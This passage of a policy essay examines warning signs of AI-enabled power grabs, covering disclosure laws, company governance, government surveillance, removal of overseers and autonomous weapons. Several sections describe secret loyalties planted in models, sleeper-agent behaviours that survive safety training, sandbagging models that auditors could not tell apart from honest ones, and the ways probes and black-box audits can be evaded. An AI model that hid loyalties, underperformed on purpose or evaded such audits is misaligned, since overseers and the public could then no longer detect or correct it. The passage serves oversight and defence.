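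VandeHei also found that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he considers the cooperation smart. These reviews make it harder for an executive to act alone, but they don't protect against executives and officials acting together, because the public can't find out which models the government blocked or why.

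On balance, the cryptography restrictions look more like protection than a bid for power. The companies reported the weaknesses, warned the public that they exist and supported a fix that would prevent the companies from using their knowledge against anyone who adopts it. Someone who wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to do none of this. The case that the restrictions are protective would be stronger if the companies said which legislators or judges had seen the details, and promised to publish the methods once most organisations had adopted the fix. Secrecy that continued long after that would be a reason to worry.

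### How much AI research still needs people

Davidson would watch the automation of AI research most closely because it could widen a company's lead. Automation also reduces the number of people who know what the company is building.

There is no good public measure of how much of this research AI does. Companies sometimes state what share of their code AI writes, but that number can approach 100% while people still choose every experiment and judge every result. The length of tasks AI can finish is a better guide. METR, a research nonprofit, times human experts on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's analysis of METR's data, as Tom's Hardware describes it, put that length at 8 to 12 hours for the best proprietary models around the start of September 2026, and found that it was doubling every 5.5 months. If that continued, the best models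 would go from 10-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, a full working week, in 11 months.

An AI that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough to run a research programme unsupervised, and a timed test has a clearer goal than most research. But officials already take the prospect of automated AI research seriously. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats full automation of AI research as a possibility California should prepare for. The state's experts have since recommended that California gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the recommendation, cites escalating concern about companies' efforts to achieve this.

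Companies have an ordinary motive to automate research because it makes them faster and saves money. Davidson and colleagues show how that motive could create a danger even when nobody is planning a coup. In their example, a company builds an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out unethical requests that happen to be legal, which might include building a hidden loyalty into the next model.

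A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that each person who works on a model has a 2% chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

where n is the number of people. With 100 people the chance is about 87%. With 10 it is 18%, and with 3 it is only 6%.

Employees don't decide independently whether to speak up, because they talk to each other and may all trust the same manager. A plotter would also try to keep the most loyal staff, so the last three people might be less likely to speak up than the average employee. But a company could train its AI systems to refuse to help a plotter and to report the attempt, which might make them more reliable than engineers at exposing it. That protection depends on how well the company controls who can retrain those systems.

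Total headcount is a poor indicator of whether power is gathering in an AI company, because a company could employ thousands of salespeople and engineers while two executives and a group of AI systems trained its next model. It would be more useful to know how many people, from how many separate teams, can inspect that model's training data and code, and whether the number is falling. A fall could have an innocent explanation, such as stricter protection against spies, but that would be less convincing if the company also refused to let outside auditors inspect the data and code.

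### Revenue, computing power and wages

An AI company's high revenue mostly shows that customers find its products useful. It can make founders and investors enormously wealthy, which adds to inequality, but it doesn't give them control of an army. Revenue is relevant to a power grab when other institutions come to depend on the company and can't easily leave, but it is a poor measure of that dependence. According to Tom's Hardware, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models, had open weights. Yet in an earlier period, from May to September 2025, proprietary models took 96% of the revenue there. Many developers can evidently switch to a cheaper model when they want to, but a ministry that had built its payment or command systems around one supplier would find switching much harder.

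Computing power is more directly useful to a plotter. It determines how many AI workers a company can run at once, and it may be the main thing needed to turn a suspected weakness in encryption into a working attack. Outsiders can estimate how much a company has from its chip purchases, data centres and electricity use, but they can't see what the machines are doing. A large total is weak evidence of a plot, because serving millions of customers also takes a great deal of computing power. The warning sign would be a large and growing share used neither for customers nor for any research project known to the rest of the company. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies share information about how they use their computing power, which would help reveal this.

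Labour's share of income is the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. If AI replaced many workers, the share would probably fall, and more income would go to the owners of AI systems and data centres. But the American share began to decline gradually in about 2000, long before today's AI, so a further fall may have nothing to do with AI companies.

A falling labour share is by itself a sign of ordinary inequality, though it could contribute to a power grab in the long run by making strikes less effective. It would probably come too late as a warning, because it is an average over the whole economy and could stay steady while a government automated the few thousand jobs that matter most in a crisis.

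### Lobbying, elections and control of votes

AI companies can also use money to change the rules that apply to them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, lost some of its safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

Almost every large industry lobbies, and legislators sometimes drop a provision because it was badly written, so lobbying and dropped provisions are weak warning signs on their own. What a company asks for is more informative than how much it spends. A company that opposes liability may just want to save money, but one that supports safety rules in public while lobbying against inspections in private is trying to avoid scrutiny, which would help someone planning a power grab.

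AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports more regulation. This spending may give the industry more influence than voters would like, but it is legal and mostly public, and the two sides are working against each other. It would be more worrying if all the leading companies jointly spent money to protect politicians who had blocked oversight.

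People also move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. One person who helped write Ziosi's report on how to implement SB 53 now works at Anthropic, and one who advised on it now works at OpenAI. Another of its writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports under that law. Some of this movement is unavoidable because few people understand frontier AI well, and a state that hires an expert is better able to question a company. But officials may be reluctant to challenge a company where they hope to work next.

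A chief executive whom the board can dismiss has to keep the board's support. Founders can avoid this with shares that carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta although he owns only a small part of the company. Shareholders can't remove a founder with this much control, even one who abuses the company's AI. The usual defence of such control is that it lets founders ignore investors who want quick profits, and a founder might use that freedom to spend more on safety.

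OpenAI and Anthropic chose different arrangements. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and the foundation's continued control was a central issue in the campaign over the company's restructuring. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of directors. In September 2026, Axios described both companies as heading towards an initial public offering, the first sale of shares to the public. American companies must disclose their voting arrangements before such a sale, so outsiders should soon be able to check this sign more easily.

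Formal control can still fail, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without its employees. If a company had automated most of its employees' work, the outcome of such a dispute would depend much more on whose instructions the AI systems followed. An assessment of a company's governance therefore needs to cover who can change those instructions, as well as who can vote.

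### What California's disclosure law reveals

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have extra duties. The table follows the summaries in two guides for company lawyers, National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*.

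| What the company provides | Who must provide it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks | Large developers | Reviewed at least once a year, with major changes reported within 30 days | The public |
| A transparency report on a model, including its intended uses and restrictions | All covered developers, with more detail from large ones | When releasing a new or substantially changed model | The public |
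| A summary of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company proposes | The Office of Emergency Services |
| A report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services |

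The frameworks are useful because they put a company's promises on record. If the company weakens a rule about its internal models, outsiders can compare the versions and ask why. It also faces a civil penalty for materially false statements about its compliance, which makes a framework more credible than an ordinary statement of values. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and even a company that barely qualifies as a large developer takes in that much revenue in less than 18 hours. The company would probably worry more about damage to its reputation than about the fine.

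The public learns much less about internal deployment. A company has to publish a transparency report before it releases a model, but it can use the model internally without publishing one. The quarterly risk summaries cover internal use and are the scheme's most relevant documents for the public, but they are confidential. According to the California Legislature, the public can't obtain them or the incident reports through public records requests. One reason for the secrecy is that a detailed account of a model's dangers could help thieves and attackers.

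State officials can read the summaries, but the companies write them, and the law wasn't designed to detect a power grab. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve particular dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. An executive who secretly used a model to plan a political campaign, or to work out which officials would support a coup, might not create a risk that fits this definition. The company could then file a complete and truthful summary without mentioning what the executive did.

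The incident reports are similarly limited. They cover events such as theft of a model's weights, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. An AI system that carries out an executive's improper order has not deceived its developer in that sense. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after they "discover" it, but Mondaq also points out that the law doesn't define that word, so companies have some room to decide when the deadline begins. Employees may know more than these documents contain, and SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers.

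The threshold for coverage is also a poor indicator of concentration. Davidson and colleagues forecast that the largest company will be able to perform 10²³ operations per second by 2030, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under 17 minutes. By then the law might cover many developers while one of them had far more computing power than the rest.

Ziosi defends California's law as a first step that produces evidence for better laws. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and then has the government verify their claims. The report finds that California still needs a stronger system for testing models, more information about serious incidents, and a way to address self-improving AI. Other states have followed California's approach. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026),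 New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

California may soon require more of AI companies. In November 2026, the Governor released recommendations that would have independent experts test models at every stage of training, development and deployment, make companies more open about automated AI research, and let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The legislature would still have to decide how much of this becomes law. None of the announced measures would require a company to state who can use its strongest internal model or what they use it for. Independent auditors with access to the usage logs could find this out. California has already passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for organisations that verify AI safety and a public register of AI auditors.

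## Hidden loyalties in AI systems and how audits look for them

Usage logs can show who uses a company's best model, but not whether the model is secretly loyal to someone. A model with a secret loyalty would answer ordinary questions normally and pass ordinary tests, so a citizen or official could use it every day and notice nothing. This makes a secret loyalty the warning sign that ordinary observers are least able to see. Specialists look for it with an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives.

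### What outsiders can see instead

Outsiders can still check whether anyone could find a secret loyalty. The simplest warning sign is that no independent group has audited the model. If a company relies only on its own tests, the public has to trust the people best placed to add a loyalty. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent groups test each model. Few groups can do this work yet, so the lack of an audit is weak evidence on its own.

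An audit report should list what the auditors could inspect. A company can truthfully advertise an independent audit even if the auditors only talked to the model. A clean result means much less if the company denied them access to the training data and the model's internals.

Anyone can often tell from public contracts whether a government relies on one AI supplier. If the police, the tax office and the army all used one company's model, a single hidden loyalty would affect all three, and they would have no other model to compare it with. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI systems from multiple providers. Hiring three contractors would not help much if all three used the same underlying model.

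Staff are more likely than outsiders to know whether senior people are exempt from logging. But anyone can ask a company to state publicly that its logs cover the chief executive and that the chief executive can't edit them.

An honest company could show all four signs, because they reveal an opportunity to hide a loyalty and not the loyalty itself.

### How an alignment audit works

An auditor usually begins with behavioural tests, such as asking the model about its aims, giving it realistic tasks in which it could favour someone, and repeating a task with only the names changed. If a model criticises every politician's tax plan except one, the auditor has something to investigate. Other AI systems can run thousands of these tests.

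Behavioural tests can miss a loyalty that shows itself only in rare circumstances. If it appears in one out of every million ordinary conversations, an auditor who runs 10,000 random conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Targeted tests do better, but the auditor has to guess whom the model might serve and when.

Auditors can avoid some of this guesswork by searching the training data for examples that reward favouritism towards a person or group. They can use another AI model to screen more text than people could read. The search works only if the company hands over all the data it used. Harmless-looking data can also pass a trait from one model to another, so finding nothing doesn't rule out a hidden loyalty.

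An auditor can study a model's internals by recording the numbers the model computes as it runs. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks these numbers down into simpler patterns, many of which match recognisable concepts. An auditor might find that a pattern linked to a particular executive is active while the model writes unrelated computer code. A simpler tool, a probe, is a small classifier trained to detect from the same numbers whether the model is behaving deceptively. Probes have detected some deliberately planted hidden behaviours, but it is unclear how well they would work if a developer had trained the model to evade them.

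Finally, the auditor reviews the code and logs to reconstruct how the company made the model. These records should show who started each training run, which data went into it and who approved the changes. The auditor also checks that the model in use is the one the company submitted for inspection. This is easy to do by comparing the cryptographic hashes of the two models' files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Logs are less useful if executives can delete entries, so an independent party should hold a copy.

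### What audit experiments have found

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a blind auditing experiment. One team trained a model to give whatever answers it believed automated graders would score highly, even when users would not want those answers. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

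The successful teams combined behavioural tests, searches of the training data and study of the model's internals. This is good evidence that audits can work and that access matters. But the exercise involved only one model and four teams, and the auditors had reason to expect a problem. Someone plotting a power grab would also try much harder to defeat the audit.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team produced models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team could not reliably tell them from honest models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that detecting a secret loyalty depends heavily on what auditors already know and what they are allowed to inspect. Conversation with the model was seldom enough on its own.

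A clean audit result is stronger evidence when the auditors have more access to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and that audits never raise false alarms. If an audit with full access catches three out of four secret loyalties, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.25%. If an audit that only talks to the model catches one in twenty, a clean result lowers the chance only to 0.95%, though the company could still announce that its model had passed.

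A company that finds a hidden behaviour may not be able to remove it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that hidden behaviours planted in models could survive standard safety training, and that training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to hide it better. If a company discovered real tampering, going back to a version from before it would be safer than retraining the compromised model until it passed an audit.

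### Public rules against helping someone seize power

A company can also train its models to refuse to help anyone with a power grab. It sets out such rules in a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and guides its training. If the spec is public, auditors can compare a model's behaviour against it and look for an explanation when the model keeps departing from it in one person's favour.

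Anthropic published the current version of its spec, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026 (announced in *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). Under it, Claude should refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic requests them (quoted in the California Law Review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Power grabs have depended on people's cooperation, so AI systems that replace those people would need to be able to refuse as well. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

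The "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rule out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic processes. They don't mention coups by name, but they would cover many steps towards a power grab. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

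| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Closest rule on power grabs | Red lines against persecution, mass surveillance and eroding civic participation | Refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately |
| Requests from the company itself | The company makes public commitments about its own conduct | The model should refuse an illegitimate request from Anthropic too |
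| General approach | Ranked rules, which models should apply in letter and spirit | Mostly character and judgement, with a few absolute limits |
| Human oversight | Models should support correction and shutdown | Models should not undermine correction or shutdown |

Two additions to OpenAI's spec could make a plot harder. A model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. A plotter might describe a coup as a training exercise, so the second safeguard depends largely on who may give that instruction. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters for power grabs because disputes about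 legitimate power are usually difficult cases.

The companies also differ on how much a model should judge for itself. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a great many people. That is a serious objection to giving models broad powers of refusal. But a model that always defers to its developer offers no protection against the developer's leaders. Anthropic's compromise is that Claude may refuse openly but should not sabotage the company's work or resist retraining. An executive who controlled retraining could therefore remove the refusal, so the rule needs to be backed by logs and shared control.

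The rules may also not cover the models that matter most. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to its mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that the constitution therefore doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. Contracts may limit what such a customer can do, but they don't train a model to refuse. Anthropic also wrote the constitution itself and can change it. A more basic criticism, published in Lawfare, is that a real constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do this.

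### Whether models follow their specs

In tests, models mostly follow their specs but still depart from them fairly often. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100 in the company's tests, which covered only text conversations, not tasks in which a model acts on its own. Models have changed a lot since then, and OpenAI said in October 2026 that its current ones did not yet fully reflect the revised spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

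These scores average over everything from honesty to tone, so they don't measure how often a model would refuse to help with a coup. A model could score well overall and still fail the few cases that matter here. OpenAI explains that training can't cover every situation and that a model may learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. Both problems would be worst in a constitutional crisis, because it hardly resembles everyday use.

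A useful test would present a power grab as a series of ordinary requests. Testers might ask a model to list officials by loyalty, then draft an order postponing an election, then change who can command a group of drones. They would also vary who was asking and include similar lawful requests, because an election office couldn't use a model that refused all work on elections.

### AI that obeys the law

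*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers make obedience to the law a firm limit on what AI agents will do for anyone, so that they refuse illegal orders. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", systems loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues think this limit matters most for agents that exercise government power. Davidson and colleagues also recommend rules requiring AI systems to follow the law.

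Requiring AI systems to follow the law is appealing because a country's laws have more democratic authority than a company's values. Officials and soldiers already have legal duties, and an AI system that takes over their work could be held to the same ones. The rule would stop a system from carrying out many plainly illegal steps, such as arresting legislators to prevent a vote.

A rule that AI systems must obey the law is much harder to apply when authorities disagree about what the law is. Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. In some situations, the robots would obey illegal orders. Adding a rule that the law comes first doesn't settle the matter if the president's lawyers call an order lawful and a court says it isn't, or if two courts disagree.

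One answer is to do nothing until the dispute is over. OpenAI's 2025 spec used this approach for conflicts between its highest-ranking rules. But inaction can help a plotter, as in Davidson's example of a coup that succeeds because most of an army's AI systems stand aside. A plotter could create a legal dispute to keep the lawful systems from intervening.

A better rule would specify in advance whose ruling counts and what AI systems may do in the meantime. For example, the systems could follow the highest court that has ruled, continue routine work, keep defending the legislature, and refuse any new use of force against citizens. Lawmakers should write this rule, because otherwise a company's engineers would settle a constitutional question through training. Even so, law-following AI would give little protection against backsliding, because a leader who controlled the legislature and the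 courts could change the law, and the systems would enforce the new law.

A related problem arises when the people instructing a system have no right to do so. The essay *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that Claude's expected behaviour is very unclear in such cases, for instance if an armed group stole the model. Under the January constitution, Claude should generally stop helping and become passive. That limits the damage a stolen copy can do, but only if the thieves don't retrain it.

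### What technical specialists can do

Engineers inside AI companies can make a secret loyalty harder to add. They can require two people from separate teams to approve each change to training data or code, keep logs that no executive can edit, and record a hash of every model before release. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that AI systems used for research refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. Engineers who build those systems can test whether they refuse, including when a request appears to come from the chief executive. These controls also help against spies and thieves, so an engineer can argue for them without accusing anyone.

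Auditors can refuse to give a general assurance after a narrow inspection. Their reports should state exactly which model they examined, what they asked to see and what the company withheld. They can measure their skill by practising on a mix of models, some with a harmless objective planted by colleagues and some without. They need the models without a planted objective to measure how often they raise false alarms.

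Researchers outside the companies have less access, but they can inspect the internals of open-weight models and develop methods that auditors later use on private ones. They can also write the missing tests on power grabs and track changes to published specs, as Mowshowitz does. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* separates behavioural evidence, some of which outsiders can collect, from evidence about a company's internal processes, and finds significant gaps in what is available. It leaves open whether organisations that adapt another company's model should publish their own specs. A ministry that retrained a purchased model could add a loyalty that the original developer's audit would not have found.

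Nobody appears to certify that a model is free of hidden loyalties. Davidson said in 2025 that no organisation did, and neither California's new framework for AI verifiers nor its register of auditors provides this certification. With current methods, an auditor could honestly certify only that particular tests, run with a stated level of access, found nothing in one version of a model. The certificate would have to lapse when the company retrained the model.

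## Signs that a government is using AI to escape its limits

A head of state who wants obedient AI can openly order ministries, police forces and armies to buy AI systems and set them up to follow instructions from the top, without hiding a loyalty in them. Much of this leaves a public trail, because governments sign contracts, issue directives and dismiss people.

Even where the law is weak, a government faces practical limits. It can't afford to watch everyone, some of its officials will refuse improper orders, and many different people control its weapons and information. AI can loosen all of these limits. Most of the evidence below is American, partly because the United States publishes more about its use of AI than most countries do. This doesn't mean that the United States has gone further than China, where documents of this kind rarely become public.

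### Surveillance and merged databases

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and even more informants to watch 16 million people. AI could do most of that work. Suppose a government wants to read everything that 10 million people write online, and each of them writes 1,000 words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day can cover 120 people, so the government would need about 83,000 readers. A language model would have to process about 13 billion tokens (word fragments) a day. At 10 cents per million tokens, a price already available for cheap models in 2025, this would cost about $1,300 a day.

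The model would misread jokes and mix up people with similar names. A government that wanted to catch criminals would find these errors a serious problem, but one that mainly wanted to frighten its critics might not.

Making records easy to search also helps with selective enforcement, or punishing opponents for offences that officials overlook in everyone else. Many people have made a mistake on a tax return or an official form, and a search across tax, benefit, immigration and travel records can find it. An early sign is therefore that officials start using records for a purpose other than the one people supplied them for. American agencies normally have to announce such a change in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Contracts and court filings often reveal more.

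In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give designated officials access to all unclassified agency records so that they could find waste and fraud. In April the tax agency, the IRS, agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE requested addresses for 1.28 million people and received roughly 47,000. In November a federal judge found that this sharing was probably unlawful and suspended it, although another judge had earlier declined to block the agreement. Matching names to addresses doesn't require AI, but ICE also gave the software company Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officers choose people to deport and track them.

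All of this has an innocent reading, since governments are entitled to look for fraud and enforce immigration law. Using the same tools against critics would be much stronger evidence of a government escaping its limits. Here the American record contains more allegations than proof that AI was involved:

- Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas. At a trial in Boston that July, an official testified that analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names, most of them from a private website that lists critics of Israel. The judge ruled that the government had unconstitutionally targeted people for their speech. The trial therefore established that officials went after critics, but not that AI chose them.
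- Reuters reported in April 2025 that officials had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that AI was scanning staff messages for hostility to the president. The agency denied it.
- In January 2026 a woman who had been observing immigration agents in Minnesota told a court that an agent had identified her by facial recognition, and that she lost her trusted-traveller status three days later. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other.

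MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, has revised its AI policy so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in it, including the list of prohibited uses. The officer has to consult other officials and record the reasons, and can't waive laws or government-wide policies. The policy still prohibits relying on AI alone to arrest people, search them or deny them benefits, but the officer could apparently waive that prohibition too, wherever no other law or policy requires it. The power to waive is weak evidence that a government is using AI to escape its limits, because a large organisation needs some way to make exceptions, but repeated secret waivers for uses that affect protesters or journalists would be strong evidence.

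The main document for military and intelligence agencies is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June. It bars them from using AI to censor free speech or to carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, dismisses these promises as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The ban does have two weaknesses. It still allows surveillance that government lawyers consider lawful, and the memo gives citizens no right they could enforce in court. Presidential orders normally include a clause ruling out such a right, so its presence here doesn't suggest any special intention to evade the ban.

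The evidence from China is more direct, although much of it comes from American companies. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system to compare police records with the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it. In February 2026 the company described a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against dissidents abroad, involving hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's investigators matched some of the reported actions to real activity online, but much of the rest relies on what the user wrote. China's domestic use of AI is better documented. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found in December 2025 that Chinese police, courts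 and prisons were all using it.

Hungary's parliament passed a law in March 2025 that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including the Budapest Pride march, and fine them. More than 100,000 people marched in June anyway, and police then said they would not pursue those who attended. In January 2026, prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor for helping to organise the march. This is clear evidence that a government gave itself the power to identify peaceful demonstrators, but not that police used it on that crowd. The law could still have deterred an unknown number of people from attending.

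### Replacing officials who might refuse

Officials can refuse an improper order, but an AI system will refuse one only if someone has designed it to. Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who deploys AI throughout the executive branch, demands that it put presidential directives first and allows only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign in protest, the president replaces them with more AI, and the courts let the programme continue.

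The number of officials who leave is a poor sign that a government is using AI to escape its limits. The US government ended 2025 with about 300,000 fewer civilian employees than it had at the start of the year, but most of those who left resigned or retired, and there is no good evidence that AI took over most of their work. Governments also have ordinary reasons to automate, such as shortening queues. It is more useful to know which decisions the AI makes, whether an official must approve each one, and who can change the AI's instructions. Letting AI decide whose tax return to audit takes away much more protection against abuse than letting it sort applications for fishing licences, which takes away very little.

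American civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, which answer some of these questions. The Pentagon doesn't have to list its individual uses, and intelligence agencies are exempt too. News reports partly fill the gap. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a trial in which AI will help manage classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The department blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction", and officials do classify far more than they need to. But people who decide what stays secret also decide what legislators and journalists can find out. This is ordinary office automation if the AI only suggests a classification and a person approves it. If the AI eventually makes the decision alone, an official who could change its settings could hide embarrassing documents without a clerk's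 help.

### Removing the people who check

The dismissal of overseers is one of the easiest signs to see. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again. Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, leaving it with too few members to make formal decisions.

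Military lawyers advise commanders on whether an order is legal. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force, and said he didn't want them to be roadblocks to the commander-in-chief's orders. Three months later he cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office roughly in half, arguing that the office duplicated other work.

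New leaders often want their own people, and some oversight offices are slow or redundant, so dismissing an oversight official is less informative than how the administration fills the post afterward. An administration that wants good oversight will soon appoint someone qualified and independent. Leaving the post empty or giving it to a loyalist may be a sign that it wants less oversight.

The Pentagon's own AI overseers fit the second pattern, at least in how few of them there are. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, on how the Pentagon applies those guidelines. In 2023 the division that helps teach staff about the guidelines was allowed to hire 10 people. By February 2026 it had filled only three of the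 posts, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

The GAO also questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps. The guidelines are also a memo, not a binding instruction. The findings suggest neglect more than a plan to escape oversight, but someone who later had such a plan would benefit just as much. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations, and a simple test of whether it follows through is whether it has filled the seven empty posts a year from now.

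### Rules on autonomous weapons

The number of armed systems each operator can direct is a more useful warning sign than the number of drones an army owns. To use a thousand drones, a government needs the cooperation of a thousand pilots if each flies one drone, but only 10 operators if each can direct 100. The 1981 coup in Ghana was carried out by 10 people.

Armies are not close to replacing most soldiers with AI. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but people still steer most of them. Many navies and air-defence units have weapons that can shoot down missiles automatically, because people react too slowly, but a government could not use these weapons to control a country.

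The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Under the 2023 version, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before deployment, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

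These rules mainly address accidents and unlawful attacks on civilians. They do much less to control who gives the orders, since an operator who is part of a coup plot can still use a drone under perfect human control to attack a parliament. Davidson and colleagues recommend a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A government could apply it by dividing the systems among separate commands and requiring two commanders to approve any armed operation at home.

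In June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so a new version was due in early September. He wanted AI systems to respect the chain of command, which the White House memo defines as the line of authority for accomplishing a lawful objective. Without the word "lawful", the definition would support systems that obeyed any order from the top. But the word doesn't settle what a weapon should do while a president and a court disagree about the law. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, assesses the memo, which keeps accountability inside the military chain of command instead of giving it to outside regulators. That works when a commander breaks the rules, but not when the order to break them comes from the top of the chain.

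Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memo to warn that a rushed rewrite could shorten testing or make it harder for commanders and operators to exercise human judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the old version covers too little, and that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system too. This matters for power grabs because one such program could direct many different weapons. Anyone reading a new version of the directive can compare it with the 2023 text on human judgement, the number of officials who must approve a weapon, and who can waive the review.

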